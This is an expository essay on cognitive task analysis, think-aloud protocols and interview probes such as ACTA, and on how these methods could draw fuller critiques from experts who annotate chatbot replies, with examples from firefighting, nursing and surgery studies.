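Klein's group turned the transcripts into several kinds of document, including the situation assessment record, which follows one incident from start to finish. For each stage, it lists the cues the expert had noticed, the goals at that time and the decisions that followed. When new information changed the expert's understanding of the situation, the record marks the change as an elaboration if the goals became more specific, or as a shift if the expert abandoned them for new ones. The commander at the laundry-chute fire made a shift when he saw smoke under the eaves.

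A critical cue inventory collects cues from many incidents. Klein and MacGregor thought its best use so far had been with paramedics, who could recognise heart attack victims before the standard symptoms appeared. The inventory of their cues became the basis for a training video. Cues were also among the hardest things to obtain, especially for fast decisions, because people were less aware of using them.

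A decision requirements table is organised by decision, so that a trainer or designer can see what each one demands. Brown and colleagues describe a close relative, the cognitive demands table, which records what was difficult, how the expert dealt with it, the common errors, and the cues and strategies that helped. Captain F's answers would fill one row:

| Decision | Why it is difficult | Cues | Common error |
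|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the fire from the front or the back | The back may be faster and safer for the crew, but water from there pushes the fire into the house | Whether anyone is inside, whether the house is worth saving, whether neighbouring buildings are at risk | Going round the back to protect the crew |

The situation assessment record is most like a single probed critique, since it ties each judgment to what the expert knew at the time. The other two are more like rubrics. The row above would give a better criterion than "attacks the seat of the fire" because it includes the conditions under which the usual answer is wrong.

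Sometimes the stories are useful on their own. Klein and MacGregor once wrote brief case studies of data analysts for a sponsor who was considering building an expert system to do the analysts' work. The sponsor dropped the project after reading them.

### What the method demands

The method requires a case that the expert remembers. In the fireground study, more than a third of the incidents were less than three months old, but four had happened more than five years earlier. The researchers thought officers remembered their most challenging fires well even after that long. Some people still can't describe a case in detail. One officer was interviewed three times and never described an incident step by step. He seemed to remember each fire by a single key experience and had little interest in the rest.

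Interviews took about two hours. Two interviewers attended 22 of the 29, because one person found it hard to follow the story, probe it and build the timeline at once. Coding then took three to seven hours per incident, and colleagues reread each analysis. With two interviewers, an incident took about two hours of the expert's time and at least seven to eleven hours of researchers' time. It yielded about five decision points, each taking around 25 minutes of the expert's time. In Ling and colleagues' study, finance professionals spent two or three minutes on each question, including reading three answers.

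The interviewer also needs skill. The 1988 guide tells interviewers to know the probes thoroughly and judge when to use each one, so they can't just read them out in order. They also have to know the field well enough to notice an option the expert has overlooked, as Captain F's interviewers did. Klein's team prepared by talking to fire chiefs and riding along on some calls.

An analyst then has to interpret the transcript. Wong (2003) complains in *Critical Decision Method data analysis* that the two main publications on the method give little guidance on how to do this. It is difficult partly because analysts add their own interpretations. In one incident, a captain ordered his crew out of a burning house moments before the floor collapsed, and credited a "sixth sense". He told the interviewers that the room was unusually hot and quiet, that water wasn't cooling it, and that the fire "didn't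 react normally". The fire turned out to be in the basement. The researchers added their own explanation, which was that heat, sound and water usually vary together in a familiar pattern, and that the cue he had acted on was a mismatch with that pattern. Anyone training a model on material like this would want to keep the expert's words separate from the analyst's.

### When the case is still on the screen

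Annotation doesn't meet several of these requirements. An annotator may judge dozens of outputs in a day and remember few of them. Each judgment takes minutes and usually involves no series of events to put on a timeline. In most cases, a two-hour interview about one chatbot reply would be excessive. Brown and colleagues recommend CTA for complex, uncertain work in which the thinking is hard to put into words, which doesn't include noticing that a reply gets a date wrong.

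Most annotation cases are also routine, but they may be better interview material than Klein and MacGregor's reasoning implies. The fireground researchers classed only 12 of their 32 incidents as primarily non-routine, and they said that many of the decision points were ordinary. They introduced Captain F's incident as a simple residential fire, and under questioning he explained his use of a standard procedure. Apparently, a few questions about a routine judgment can be useful if there is a plausible alternative to ask about. In annotation there often is one, because the annotator has just rejected another output.

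A visible case makes other parts of the interview easier. The commander's smoke is gone by the time of the interview, so the interviewer has to take his word for its colour. When a physician objects to a reply about jaw pain, the physician can point to the sentence and the interviewer can check that it is there. The timeline can simply follow the order in which the physician read the material. The interviewer can ask what the physician suspected after reading the patient's message, before seeing either reply, and whether anything in the replies changed that.

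Comparisons also become easier. Klein's team seldom had two officers' accounts of the same fire and had to ask commanders to imagine what a novice would do. A developer can give the same reply to three physicians and a medical student and see what each notices.

The expert also doesn't have to rely on memory. Klein and MacGregor asked about past events partly because unusual fires can't be scheduled and people handling an emergency are usually unwilling to narrate their thoughts. A developer can show the physician a difficult reply at any time and ask them to think aloud while reading it.

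## What does thinking aloud capture, and does it change the judgment?

By 1980 most psychologists distrusted what people said about their own thinking. They accepted such reports as a source of hypotheses but not as evidence for them, and they treated thinking aloud as a form of introspection. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the inaccurate reports arose because researchers had asked people for information that had never been in their minds, so people had to guess.

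They say that people can report what passes through short-term memory, which holds the few items a person is attending to (perhaps four). Long-term memory holds far more, but people can talk about something stored there only after bringing it into short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head can report the 7, the carried 3 and the 315 as they come up. But if she adds 3 and 4, she can report only the 7, because the answer to a practised sum comes straight from long-term memory with no steps in between.

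A spoken report should hardly disturb the speaker's thinking if the information was already in mind. Otherwise, the speaker has to produce it, which means thinking about something else.

### Saying and explaining

Ericsson and Simon divided speech during a task into three levels, according to how much work the speaker has to do before speaking.

| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Expected effect on the task |
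|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says words or numbers already in mind | Intermediate results in mental arithmetic | None |
| 2 | Puts an image or impression into words | Naming the shapes and colours on a slide | Slower, otherwise unchanged |
| 3 | Selects, infers or explains | Giving a reason for each move in a puzzle | The thinking itself may change |

The instruction "Say what you are thinking" calls for Levels 1 and 2, while "Explain why" calls for Level 3, since people often act without having a reason in mind. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, add that people who explain themselves have to make sense to a listener, so they spell out their thoughts, correct themselves and tend to choose more orderly methods because those are easier to describe.

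Level 3 also covers some instructions that sound harmless. In one of the examples from 1980, drivers had to report every hazard they saw, so they constantly had to check whether what they had noticed counted as a hazard. An annotator who has to call out every error as she reads a model's output would be doing much the same.

### Giving the instruction

People find it surprisingly hard not to explain their thoughts. In the website-testing script from *Think Aloud Design Kit* (Vaniea, 2024), the researcher therefore tells participants not to plan or try to explain what they say, and adds, "Just act as if you were alone, speaking to yourself loudly." She demonstrates by counting the windows in her mother's house from memory, and the participant practises by multiplying 120 by 8. After that, she answers no questions, and if the participant goes quiet, she says only "please keep talking".

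Small changes in the wording of the instructions matter. *think alouds*, a set of notes on a 1994 handbook, recommends "Try to say everything that goes through your mind" over "tell me what you think", because the second sounds like a request for an opinion. An expert whose job is to give opinions on model outputs would be especially likely to hear it that way. The notes also suggest warming up on a similar but easier task for a few minutes to a quarter of an hour, and ending the session early if the person doesn't understand what to do.

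Ericsson and Simon's 1998 article uses 24 times 36 as a warm-up and gives "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four" and "seven twenty" as samples of what people say. The speaker is multiplying 24 by 6 to get 144 and then by 30 to get 720. Nobody would explain multiplication to another person this way, which is a good sign that the speaker isn't trying to explain it.

### What it does to accuracy and time

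In an experiment by Karpf that Ericsson and Simon describe, people had to work out which feature of a pair of letters, such as size or colour, decided the right answer. Forty of them thought aloud and 20 worked silently. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but the people thinking aloud took around 50% longer.

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* Plain thinking aloud had almost no average effect on accuracy (a correlation of −0.03, from nearly 3,500 participants). Performance improved when researchers told people to describe or explain their thoughts. Both kinds of speaking tended to lengthen the task. Ericsson was testing his own theory, but Double and Birney (2019) accept the result in their review, *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*.

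Thinking aloud can affect particular people or tasks even when its average effect is zero. Double and Birney describe a case in which older adults who thought aloud while solving Raven's matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, scored about 11 IQ points higher than those who worked silently. Younger adults gained nothing, and nobody knows why the older ones did.

In two experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs, those who had to give a reason for each move needed fewer moves. In the later experiment, people who gave their reasons silently did just as well as people who spoke them, so the improvement apparently came from having to find a reason rather than from speaking.

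The only highly skilled participants in the studies of concurrent explanation that Ericsson and Simon reviewed were psychologists making clinical judgments. They judged two series of cases. For the second, some of them had to talk through their judgments, and the experimenter asked for more whenever a case seemed to need it. These psychologists then weighed the clues in a case differently than before, and took two or three times as long as those who worked silently. Ericsson and Simon think explaining had replaced quick recognition with slower, more deliberate reasoning. A developer might welcome that, since more careful judgments are usually better, but Ericsson and Simon don't say whether these were.

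If that happens to annotators, the critique may no longer match the vote. A physician who prefers reply B at a glance might prefer it for different reasons after explaining every step, or might no longer prefer it. Nvidia's annotators vote before they write, which partly protects the vote, but they know they will have to justify it.

Evidence from people judging text is mixed. When 25 raters scored some English essays silently and others while thinking aloud, most were about as severe either way (a correlation of 0.83), but a few raters' severity changed significantly. Sixteen called thinking aloud tiring or very difficult. Six said hearing their own voice made them second-guess themselves, and seven said they were aware of an audience. Still, 19 believed their scores hadn't changed. The raters always did the silent scoring first, and on different essays, so the order or the essays may have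 caused the changes, rather than speaking.

Double and Birney found in their own experiments that just asking people how confident they were in each answer helped those who were already sure of their reasoning and made the others do worse. Adding a confidence rating to an annotation form may therefore affect annotators' answers as well as measure their confidence.

### What goes unsaid

The biggest thing missing from a think-aloud protocol is the process of recognition. Ericsson and Simon estimate that recognition takes 50 to 100 milliseconds, and only its result reaches short-term memory. Chess grandmasters thinking aloud often failed to mention what had led them directly to a move.

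Practice widens the gap, as Nathan and colleagues also assumed. Ericsson and Simon compare a practised skill to a compiled computer program, which runs about ten times faster than one interpreted line by line but no longer shows its intermediate results.

Thinking aloud can still be useful with experts, because expertise is not all recognition. In their 1998 article, Ericsson and Simon report that experts in many fields voice planning, evaluation and reasoning when they think aloud, and that these are part of what makes them better. This fits Klein's figures for difficult decisions. A protocol from the laundry-chute fire would probably have included the commander's doubts about his first reading of the fire, but it might have had very little on how he knew what kind of fire it was.

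People also fall silent when a task becomes hard, because speaking and thinking compete for the same limited attention. But a hard passage is where a developer would most like to hear from the expert. Nine of the 25 essay raters said they hadn't managed to voice all their thoughts, and six of the nine were experienced.

An expert's silence about something while thinking aloud is weak evidence that they didn't consider it. The psychologist Karl Duncker wrote that a protocol, the record of what someone says while thinking aloud, is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". A physician who reads a reply aloud and never mentions the dose of painkiller may have checked it at a glance and found it fine, or may have missed it.

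### Speaking during the task or just after it

An expert can also do the task in silence and describe her thoughts afterwards. This retrospective report doesn't disturb the task, unless knowing that questions will follow changes how she works. It also suits people who judge text, because it is hard to read one set of words while speaking another. Some evidence from essay rating suggests that reading aloud draws attention to small faults and makes it harder to follow the whole text.

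The drawback of reporting afterward is that the expert forgets some of what she was thinking. If she reports immediately, some of her thoughts are still in short-term memory and help her recall the rest. Ericsson and Simon expected reports to get worse with delay, especially after many similar items, when she confuses her memories of one with those of another.

They were most sceptical of general questions at the end of a session, such as "How did you do these tasks?" To answer, people may combine the few cases they remember, or fall back on what they believe one ought to do. An expert who has to write down her criteria after a day of scoring is answering a question of this kind. (A critical decision interview also looks back, sometimes over years, but it keeps to a single incident.)

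Retrospective reports can also make a gradual process look sudden. In a study by Durkin, people solving block puzzles aloud sometimes said the answer had come to them suddenly, but the recordings always contained the steps that had led up to it. If Durkin had only asked them afterwards, the study would probably have missed those steps.

For short judgments, the best compromise may be to have the expert read one output silently and then talk through it immediately, with the text still in front of her. But by then she already knows her verdict and may shape her account to fit it.

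### The cost of coding the recordings

Cognitive scientists largely gave up the think-aloud method because they had to transcribe and code every recording by hand, which limited many studies to a handful of participants. Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) used language models for most of this work in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*.

In one study, 640 people thought aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players use basic arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. For example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Another 60 people played without being told to speak. Each person got ten problems, with three minutes for each. Software checked the microphone every 20 seconds and prompted quiet players in the think-aloud group to say more.

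A speech-to-text model transcribed the recordings. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then turned each transcript into a graph of the player's search, in which every point is a set of numbers still available and every line is an operation the player considered. Two of the researchers coded 50 problems by hand for comparison, averaging a little over eight hours each, or ten minutes per problem. At that rate, all 4,947 usable recordings would have taken 816 hours to code by hand, while the model coded them in under two hours for $74.

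The model agreed with the two researchers less than they agreed with each other, though its graphs usually looked sensible. It was a 2024 model, and newer ones would probably do better.

Players solved only 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the rest. The recordings showed that 47% of those who failed a division problem had never tried dividing, which their answers alone could not have shown. For these players, the difficulty seems to have been thinking of division at all.

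Wurgaft and colleagues also compared the two groups on the same problems. The people thinking aloud solved 49% and the silent players 53%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.067). Those thinking aloud took longer, averaging 125 seconds instead of 118, which is unlikely to be chance. With a three-minute limit, the slowdown itself would leave a few more problems unsolved. The same problems were hard for both groups, so there was no sign that speaking changed how people approached them.

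This mostly answers the old objection about the cost of coding. At about one and a half cents per recording, coding cost far less than the participants, whose basic pay totaled around $4,400. The difference would be much greater with physicians or lawyers. The expert's time is still expensive, including the warm-up and any extra time that thinking aloud takes.

Getting people to talk is still a problem. Wurgaft and colleagues had to discard 1,240 of 6,400 recordings, almost a fifth, because the player had said nothing relevant. They also had to filter out stock phrases such as "Thank you", which the transcription model tends to produce from silence. If an expert pauses over a difficult paragraph, the transcript might include words she never said.

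The experiment also leaves open whether automated coding would work for critiques. The players were members of the public solving problems, not experts judging someone else's work. A model can check each step in a graph of their reasoning because the game has a small set of legal moves, which a critique does not have. Even in the game, the graphs could not represent a remark like "There has to be some multiplication here," which is a hunch about what the answer should contain. Such hunches may be the most useful part of a critique.

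### What a spoken critique adds

People who judge writing for a living can think aloud without a researcher in the room. In *The Impact of Rater Experience and Essay Quality on Rater Behavior*, Sahan (2021) gave 33 raters at Turkish universities written guidelines and a sample video, then had them score English essays. Each had to think aloud while scoring 16 essays, and Sahan obtained 446 of the 528 expected protocols. The raters also wrote 5,425 short explanations of their scores. They paid more attention to grammar, style and spelling in weak essays, and more to ideas and rhetoric in strong ones. A developer who saw only the scores could easily miss this difference.

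In this invented recording, a physician thinks aloud while reading about the woman with the aching jaw: "Sixty-one, jaw aches on the stairs… stops when she rests. Heart? Right, reply A. Painkiller, okay… soft food… no, hang on. Dentist? Did it ask about her chest? No."

The physician's written critique, "misses possible cardiac cause", gives her conclusion but not the order of her reasoning. In the recording, she suspects a heart problem before reading either reply, so the suspicion can't be a reaction to reply A. She doesn't object to the painkiller, starts to object at the soft food, then looks for a question and doesn't find it. A developer could match these remarks to the text to see which words came just before each one.

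There is some evidence that people voice their doubts as they have them. In one of Ericsson's own experiments, people solving a sliding-tile puzzle criticized a pair of moves aloud every time they took the pair back.

Speaking is also faster than typing. *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites average speeds of 161 words a minute for speaking and 53 for typing. At those rates, a 70-word comment like those in *HelpSteer3* takes 26 seconds to say and 79 to type. When eight experienced annotators described images for the study, speaking took 117 seconds per image and typing took 199, and the spoken descriptions contained more detail. The time saved may be smaller for expert critiques, because criticising an argument is harder than describing a picture and experts spend part of their time deciding what to say.

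People may also say different things when they speak than when they write. According to *Voice Interaction With Conversational AI Could Facilitate Thoughtful Reflection and Substantive Revision* (2025), Chalfonte and colleagues found in 1991 that co-authors who recorded spoken comments on each other's drafts focused more on larger issues, and corrected their own comments more, than those who wrote their comments. Ericsson and Simon mention a creativity test in which written answers differed markedly from spoken ones in number and kind. The difference was linked to people judging and censoring their ideas as they wrote.

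Censoring one's thoughts while writing can be useful. Ericsson and Simon note that many scientists told researchers that writing was the best way to improve their thinking, because they could criticise an idea once it was on the page. A physician who has to write a full sentence about the jaw pain may notice that she is less sure than she sounded. Writing may be better when a developer wants her most considered opinion, while a recording is better for finding out how she reached it.

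Even the recording leaves out the cue that prompted the physician's judgment. She says "Heart?" and moves on because she recognised the pattern faster than she could describe it. A developer can't tell whether she was responding to the stairs, the relief with rest, the patient's age or all three together, and asking her to "please keep talking" won't reveal it.

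## How do cue-based probes work?

The quickest way to find out what made the physician think of the heart is to ask her which words in the patient's message suggested it. This takes seconds, and she doesn't have to recall a memorable case or patiently narrate her reading. The best-known set of such questions came out of a project for the US Navy in the 1990s.

The Navy's course designers wanted to teach the judgment of experienced sailors, which the training manuals didn't cover. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) explains that the Navy's guidance suggested interviewing experts but gave little detail on how, and warned that it took considerable effort. So the designers mostly relied on existing documents and on instructors' ability to explain their own expertise. The instructors tended to think that people learned such skills only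 at sea, and feared that trying to write the skills down would produce a list of procedures.

The research team, most of whom worked at Klein's company, set out to simplify the critical decision method. Militello (2026) recalls in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* that they started with the parts new interviewers found hardest, such as getting an expert to think of a suitable incident. They developed Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA), which consists of three interviews that people can use together or separately and a table for combining the answers. In 1998, Militello and Hutton presented it to a wider readership in *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)*.

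### Three interviews and a table

The interviewer starts with a task diagram, asking the expert to break a task into three to six steps and say which need judgment, assessment or problem solving. This usually takes 20 minutes or less, and the limit of six steps keeps the expert from going into detail. For a physician comparing two replies, the steps might be reading the patient's message, forming a suspicion, checking each reply against that suspicion, and choosing one. The interviewer would probably spend the rest of the interview on how the physician forms the suspicion and checks the replies.

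The knowledge audit comes next, and the team designed it to fit into an hour. The interviewer works through a list of things that experts do better than novices. For each one, the interviewer briefly explains the idea and asks for a real example. The interviewer then asks what cues and strategies the expert relied on, and why a less experienced person would find this hard. The wording below is slightly shortened.

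| Probe | Question |
|---|---|
| Past and future | Have you ever walked into the middle of a situation and known how it arose and where it was heading? |
| Big picture | What are the main things you have to know and keep track of? |
| Noticing | Has something ever popped out at you that other people missed? |
| Tricks of the trade | Have you found ways of working smart, or of doing more with less? |
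| Improvising | Can you think of a time when you improvised, or saw a chance to do something better? |
| Self-monitoring | When have you realised that you had to change how you were working? |
| Anomalies (optional) | When have you spotted something out of the ordinary, or known that something was amiss? |
| Equipment difficulties (optional) | Has the equipment ever pointed one way and your own judgment another? |

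One fire commander's example of noticing was hearing victims breathe during a search. To do this, both partners stop, hold their breath and listen. Novices find this hard because their breathing apparatus is noisy, and they sometimes mistake the sound of their own breath for a victim's. A course designer who knew only that crews should listen for victims would probably not think to teach them to hold their breath.

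The anomalies question was second on the list in 1995 but had become optional by 1997. Omissions matter a lot in critiques of text, so the question probably belongs among the basic ones there.

In the simulation interview, the interviewer supplies the incident, so the expert doesn't have to remember one. The expert reads or watches a difficult scenario, imagines being in charge and lists the main events. For each event, the interviewer asks what the expert would do, what they think is going on, what information led them to think so, and what mistakes an inexperienced person would make. In one fire scenario, a novice's likely mistake was to ventilate the attic, which would draw the fire upwards and spread it. In an early version of the interview, the question about what was going on came before the question about what to do, but people telling a story tend to start with what they did.

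The scenario doesn't have to be realistic. Militello and colleagues were surprised to find that a page of text worked as long as the situation was challenging.

Finally, the interviewer combines answers from several experts, ideally three to five, into a cognitive demands table. One row from the firefighting interviews covers where to search after an explosion. Novices start at the source and work outwards, because that is right for most incidents. Experts start where they are most likely to find people and check the building's safety data sheets for dangerous chemicals.

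### What graduate students did with it

The team tested ACTA on 23 psychology graduate students who had never done a cognitive task analysis, and paid them $250 each. Twelve studied how fire commanders size up a fire, and 11 studied how electronic warfare technicians on ships decide which detected signals are threats.

Every student attended a two-hour class that covered CTA, the job being studied, and how to fill in a cognitive demands table. Eleven then had six hours of training in ACTA. The researchers told the other 12 to prepare whatever questions they thought would work. Each student led one interview and watched another, in three-hour slots. They then had four hours to write a table, at least ten learning objectives, and some revisions to a training manual.

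Two of the researchers, who did not know which group had written which table, counted the items that concerned thinking rather than facts or actions. Experienced firefighters and technicians rated the rest. The averages were:

| Measure | Fire: ACTA | Fire: own questions | Electronic warfare: ACTA | Electronic warfare: own questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table items about thinking | 92% | 93% | 94% | 80% |
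| Table content that only experienced people would know | 95% | 93% | 90% | 79% |
| Table content relevant to a commander or supervisor | 73% | 88% | 87% | 93% |
| Learning objectives rated accurate | 94% | 91% | 51% | 58% |

Students who made up their own questions did about as well as the ACTA students, whose results were strong except for accuracy in electronic warfare. The clearest difference was in confidence in leading an interview, which the ACTA students rated at 4.2 out of 5 and the others at 3.3. Militello's 2026 summary of the evaluation reports that the ACTA students succeeded but leaves out the comparison with the other students.

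The comparison is too weak to show that the probes are useless. Each group had only five or six students per field, and some students were much better interviewers than others. The control group had also, in effect, taken a shorter CTA course. They had learned to fill in the table before doing any interviews, so some may have turned its headings into questions ("What are the common errors?").

These results are mildly encouraging for a company wondering whether its annotation staff could question experts. People who knew almost nothing about a field collected material that experts mostly accepted, and two hours of instruction may have been enough. Militello and colleagues suspect that learning what kind of information to look for accounted for much of the students' success. If so, a form with the right headings might be nearly as useful as training in the full method. But 11 of the 23 students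 had some formal training in interviewing, which most annotation staff presumably lack. The study also didn't test whether experts could put the questions to themselves, which the researchers list as something to investigate.

In electronic warfare, where accuracy was low, the raters often knew what a student must have meant even though the student had used the wrong term. Staff who summarise a specialist's answers in their own words will make similar mistakes, so they should keep the original wording.

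These ratings cover only what the students wrote down, not what they missed. Militello and colleagues believe that simpler methods recover less. Two experienced interviewers held critical decision interviews with five experts in the same fields, and their tables went into much more depth, but five interviews were too few for a proper comparison. *Protocols for CTA*, a handbook of such methods, lists the knowledge audit under "bootstrapping methods", next to reading documents, which suggests that the audit is a way to prepare for deeper interviews.

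The full set of ACTA interviews also doesn't save the expert any time, since a three-hour slot is longer than a typical critical decision interview. It saves time on training the interviewer and analysing the notes. For annotation, ACTA's main attraction is that someone can use a single question on its own, which takes a minute to ask.

### Replaying what the expert looked at

When an interviewer asks what an expert noticed, she has to remember it. In cued recall, she comments on a replay of her own work, which may show her screen, her mouse and keyboard actions, or her gaze. For a gaze replay, an eye tracker records where she looks, and software overlays this on the original text or image. The physician might see that she went back to the words "climbs stairs" before reading either reply, and the interviewer could ask what she was thinking then.

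Van Gog (2006), in *Uncovering the problem-solving process to design effective worked examples*, measured what a replay adds. Twenty-six people looked for faults in simulated electrical circuits. On different tasks, they described their thinking aloud as they worked, afterwards from memory, or afterwards while watching a replay of their eye movements and mouse and keyboard actions. Van Gog then counted four kinds of remark in these descriptions.

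| Kind of remark | More than plain recall when thinking aloud? | More than plain recall with a replay? |
|---|---|---|
| What the person did | Yes | Yes |
| Why, in terms of how circuits work | Yes | No |
| How, in terms of strategy | Yes | Yes |
| Thoughts about their own thinking | No | Yes |

The replay clearly helped people who would otherwise have relied on memory. It was not shown to be better than thinking aloud, and it did not bring out more of the "why" remarks, which matter most in a critique. Seeing where she looked may remind an expert of what she was doing but not of the principle behind it.

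Replays may have a bigger advantage when people can't easily talk during the task. In *Uncovering video-based learning processes* (2026), 26 students watched three videos, and the gaze replay drew out more information than thinking aloud or plain recall. People who talk over a video miss some of what the speaker says, much as talking interferes with reading.

Both studies measured how much people said, and people who say more are not necessarily more accurate. In *Uncovering cognitive processes*, Van Gog, Brand-Gruwel and colleagues presume that a replay leads to fewer omissions and fabrications than plain recall. That is plausible for omissions, but a person who sees her gaze rest on a word and can't remember why may make up a reason.

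Gaze records can be informative even without commentary. Van Gog compared the five most expert participants with the five least expert on one of the circuits. At the start, the more expert group spent a larger share of their time looking at a component closely related to the fault. Thinking aloud may not reveal such differences. But most annotators have no eye tracker, and a screen recording shows where someone scrolled and clicked, not which phrase they reread.

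### Changing one detail

A replay might show that the physician reread the line about the stairs, but not whether the line affected her judgment. To find out, the interviewer can change that line and use a contrast probe, in which the expert judges two cases that are identical except for one detail. The interviewer then checks whether the verdict or the reason changes.

The stairs, the relief with rest and the patient's age may each have contributed to the physician's "Heart?" If the interviewer changes the patient's age from 61 to 19 and the physician becomes much less worried about the heart, age was one of the cues. Now suppose the patient is 61 again, but her jaw aches when she chews instead of when she climbs stairs. The physician would probably still reject reply A, but because jaw pain on chewing at that age can signal inflamed arteries in the head, which can cause blindness. A developer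 who recorded only the verdicts would see no change and wrongly conclude that the stairs didn't matter. The interviewer therefore has to ask for the reason each time.

Changing one detail at a time can also mislead if any two of the three cues would have been enough, because removing one would make no difference. Testing every combination of three details takes eight cases, and five details take 32. Asking "What would have to change for you to reverse this?" takes much less work. Captain F was answering a question like this when he listed the conditions for attacking a fire from the back. The answer is only the expert's prediction of her own judgment, but the interviewer can check it by writing the changed case and showing it to her.

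ACTA originally included a related question about other ways to interpret the situation and other actions the expert might take. Militello and colleagues dropped it because the students couldn't distinguish the answers from those about novices' errors. The question should be easier for an annotator who has just compared two replies.

The repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly introduced in the 1950s, uses contrasts to identify the dimensions a person judges by. The interviewer shows the expert three replies and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The physician might say that two look for danger and the third takes the complaint at face value. This pair of opposites becomes a scale. After several sets of three, she rates every reply on every scale, and the interviewer can see which scales correlate with her overall preferences.

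The expert chooses these scales herself instead of using the criteria in a ready-made rubric. She may still offer "clear" and "unclear", so the interviewer has to ask what makes a reply clear. The method also requires many ratings, such as 80 for ten replies on eight scales.

### Which questions suit a finished text

ACTA's designers had jobs like firefighting in mind, and Brown and colleagues describe CTA as suited to work in which people make decisions in real time while juggling competing demands. Annotating a chatbot's reply is different, because the reply doesn't change while the expert reads it. The simulation interview is the closest to annotation, because the interviewer supplies the case, which can be a written one. Experts in these interviews often want to criticise the scenario, and interviewers are told to put this off until the end. An annotator's job is to criticise the text,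 so the interviewer would want the criticism first.

An interviewer can reuse several of the audit's questions by changing only their tense. She can ask what stood out in the reply, what the expert expected to find but didn't, whether the advice fits everything the patient said, and what a novice would have missed. These questions also suit images, where an expert can point to a spot she can't describe.

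The question about past and future applies to unfolding events, which many texts describe. For example, the physician can say what would probably happen to the patient if she followed reply A. The question makes less sense for a poem or a summary.

The questions about improvising, tricks of the trade and self-monitoring are about how someone does a job. An annotator would answer them by describing how she works, perhaps saying that she checks doses first or that she had started to skim. Her manager might find these answers useful, but they aren't critiques of the reply.

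The equipment question may be more useful here than it was in the Navy. It was meant to identify when experts distrust their instruments, because novices usually believe the readings. A fluent reply with tidy references can mislead an inexperienced reader in the same way, so an interviewer could ask the expert where the reply sounded right but they doubted it.

No question can bring out an expert's use of a cue that the material doesn't contain. Militello describes a course that teaches physicians to recognise sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Interviews had identified cold hands and feet, and how fast colour returns to pressed skin, as important cues. The course designers wrapped a mannequin's hands and feet in ice and used videos and screenshots to show the skin. A single still image couldn't show how fast the colour returned. If a written case mentions cold hands, someone else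 has already felt them and judged them important, so a physician's critique of the case can't show whether she would have thought to check.

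## How much more do these methods recover than a plain explanation?

To measure what an explanation leaves out, researchers need a list of everything it could have contained. Nobody has such a list for critiques of a chatbot's reply. Surgical operations are easier to study because researchers can list the steps of an operation and count how many a surgeon mentions.

### What surgeons left out

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers asked them to think aloud and to describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as they could. The trainees only watched.

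Afterwards, each surgeon described the procedure again from memory and tried to add anything missing. Then the lead researcher, who had reviewed the recordings, questioned each of them with probes. The answers went into a checklist of 26 essential steps and another of decision points, and the team marked the teaching sessions against both. (The article gives the number of decision points as 14 in some places and 16 in others. The percentages fit 16.)

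| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained (how to do them) | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Surgeon C named half the steps but explained how to do only a quarter of them, much like the physician who writes only "misses possible cardiac cause".

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to practice, writing that experts have "literally lost access" to what they do. That seems too strong, because the same surgeons supplied the material for both lists once somebody questioned them. Some checklist items, such as getting the patient's consent and making sure the equipment works, also have little to do with automatic skill. A surgeon might leave these out of an explanation because any trainee knows them. Sullivan and colleagues don't report which items each surgeon missed, so it is hard to say how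 many were just too obvious to mention.

Combining the surgeons' decisions into one list also makes each surgeon look more forgetful. Suppose three surgeons each make ten decisions, six that all three share and four that are personal habits. The combined list has 18 decisions, so a surgeon who describes all ten of her own scores only 56%. The researchers limited this effect by keeping only the steps they considered essential, but one analyst did the work and had no independent standard to check it against.

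Some decisions may not have come up. The team filmed each surgeon with one patient, and a surgeon has no reason to discuss which wire loop to use on a polyp if the patient has no polyps. Sullivan and colleagues accept that a harder case might have prompted the surgeons to say more.

### From 20 steps to 31

The most useful comparison comes from *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), because the researchers recorded what the same surgeons said before and after prompting. Three surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open a patient's airway through the front of the neck, on camera and then gave CTA interviews. The researchers also interviewed three other surgeons and drew up a list of 46 steps.

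While teaching, the surgeons left out 71% of the steps that concerned clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, though the list had only five decisions. They mentioned about half of the 27 actions but again explained how to do far fewer (13%).

Each surgeon began the interview by describing the operation without prompts. These descriptions covered an average of 20 of the 46 steps, close to the 18 or so the surgeons had covered while teaching. With prompts, the average rose to 31, about 50% more than they had volunteered.

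This is probably the best single estimate of what questioning adds, but the prompts always came second, so they also gave the surgeons more time. Nobody tested whether the surgeons would have added several steps anyway if the interviewer had waited and asked, "Anything else?"

The prompts added 11 steps to the average surgeon's account, but that account still lacked 15 of the 46 steps, which must have come from other people's interviews. Some of the 15 may be differences in technique. Still, a developer with money for more of the physician's time should consider spending it on a second physician.

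*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest advantage for CTA, but its comparison is the weakest. The researchers asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury, into the main artery of the thigh. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory, and five did so with visual aids and surgical instruments. The tenth, chosen at random, was interviewed using CTA. The CTA description was about 70% more complete and accurate than the others, and the unaided surgeons omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions.

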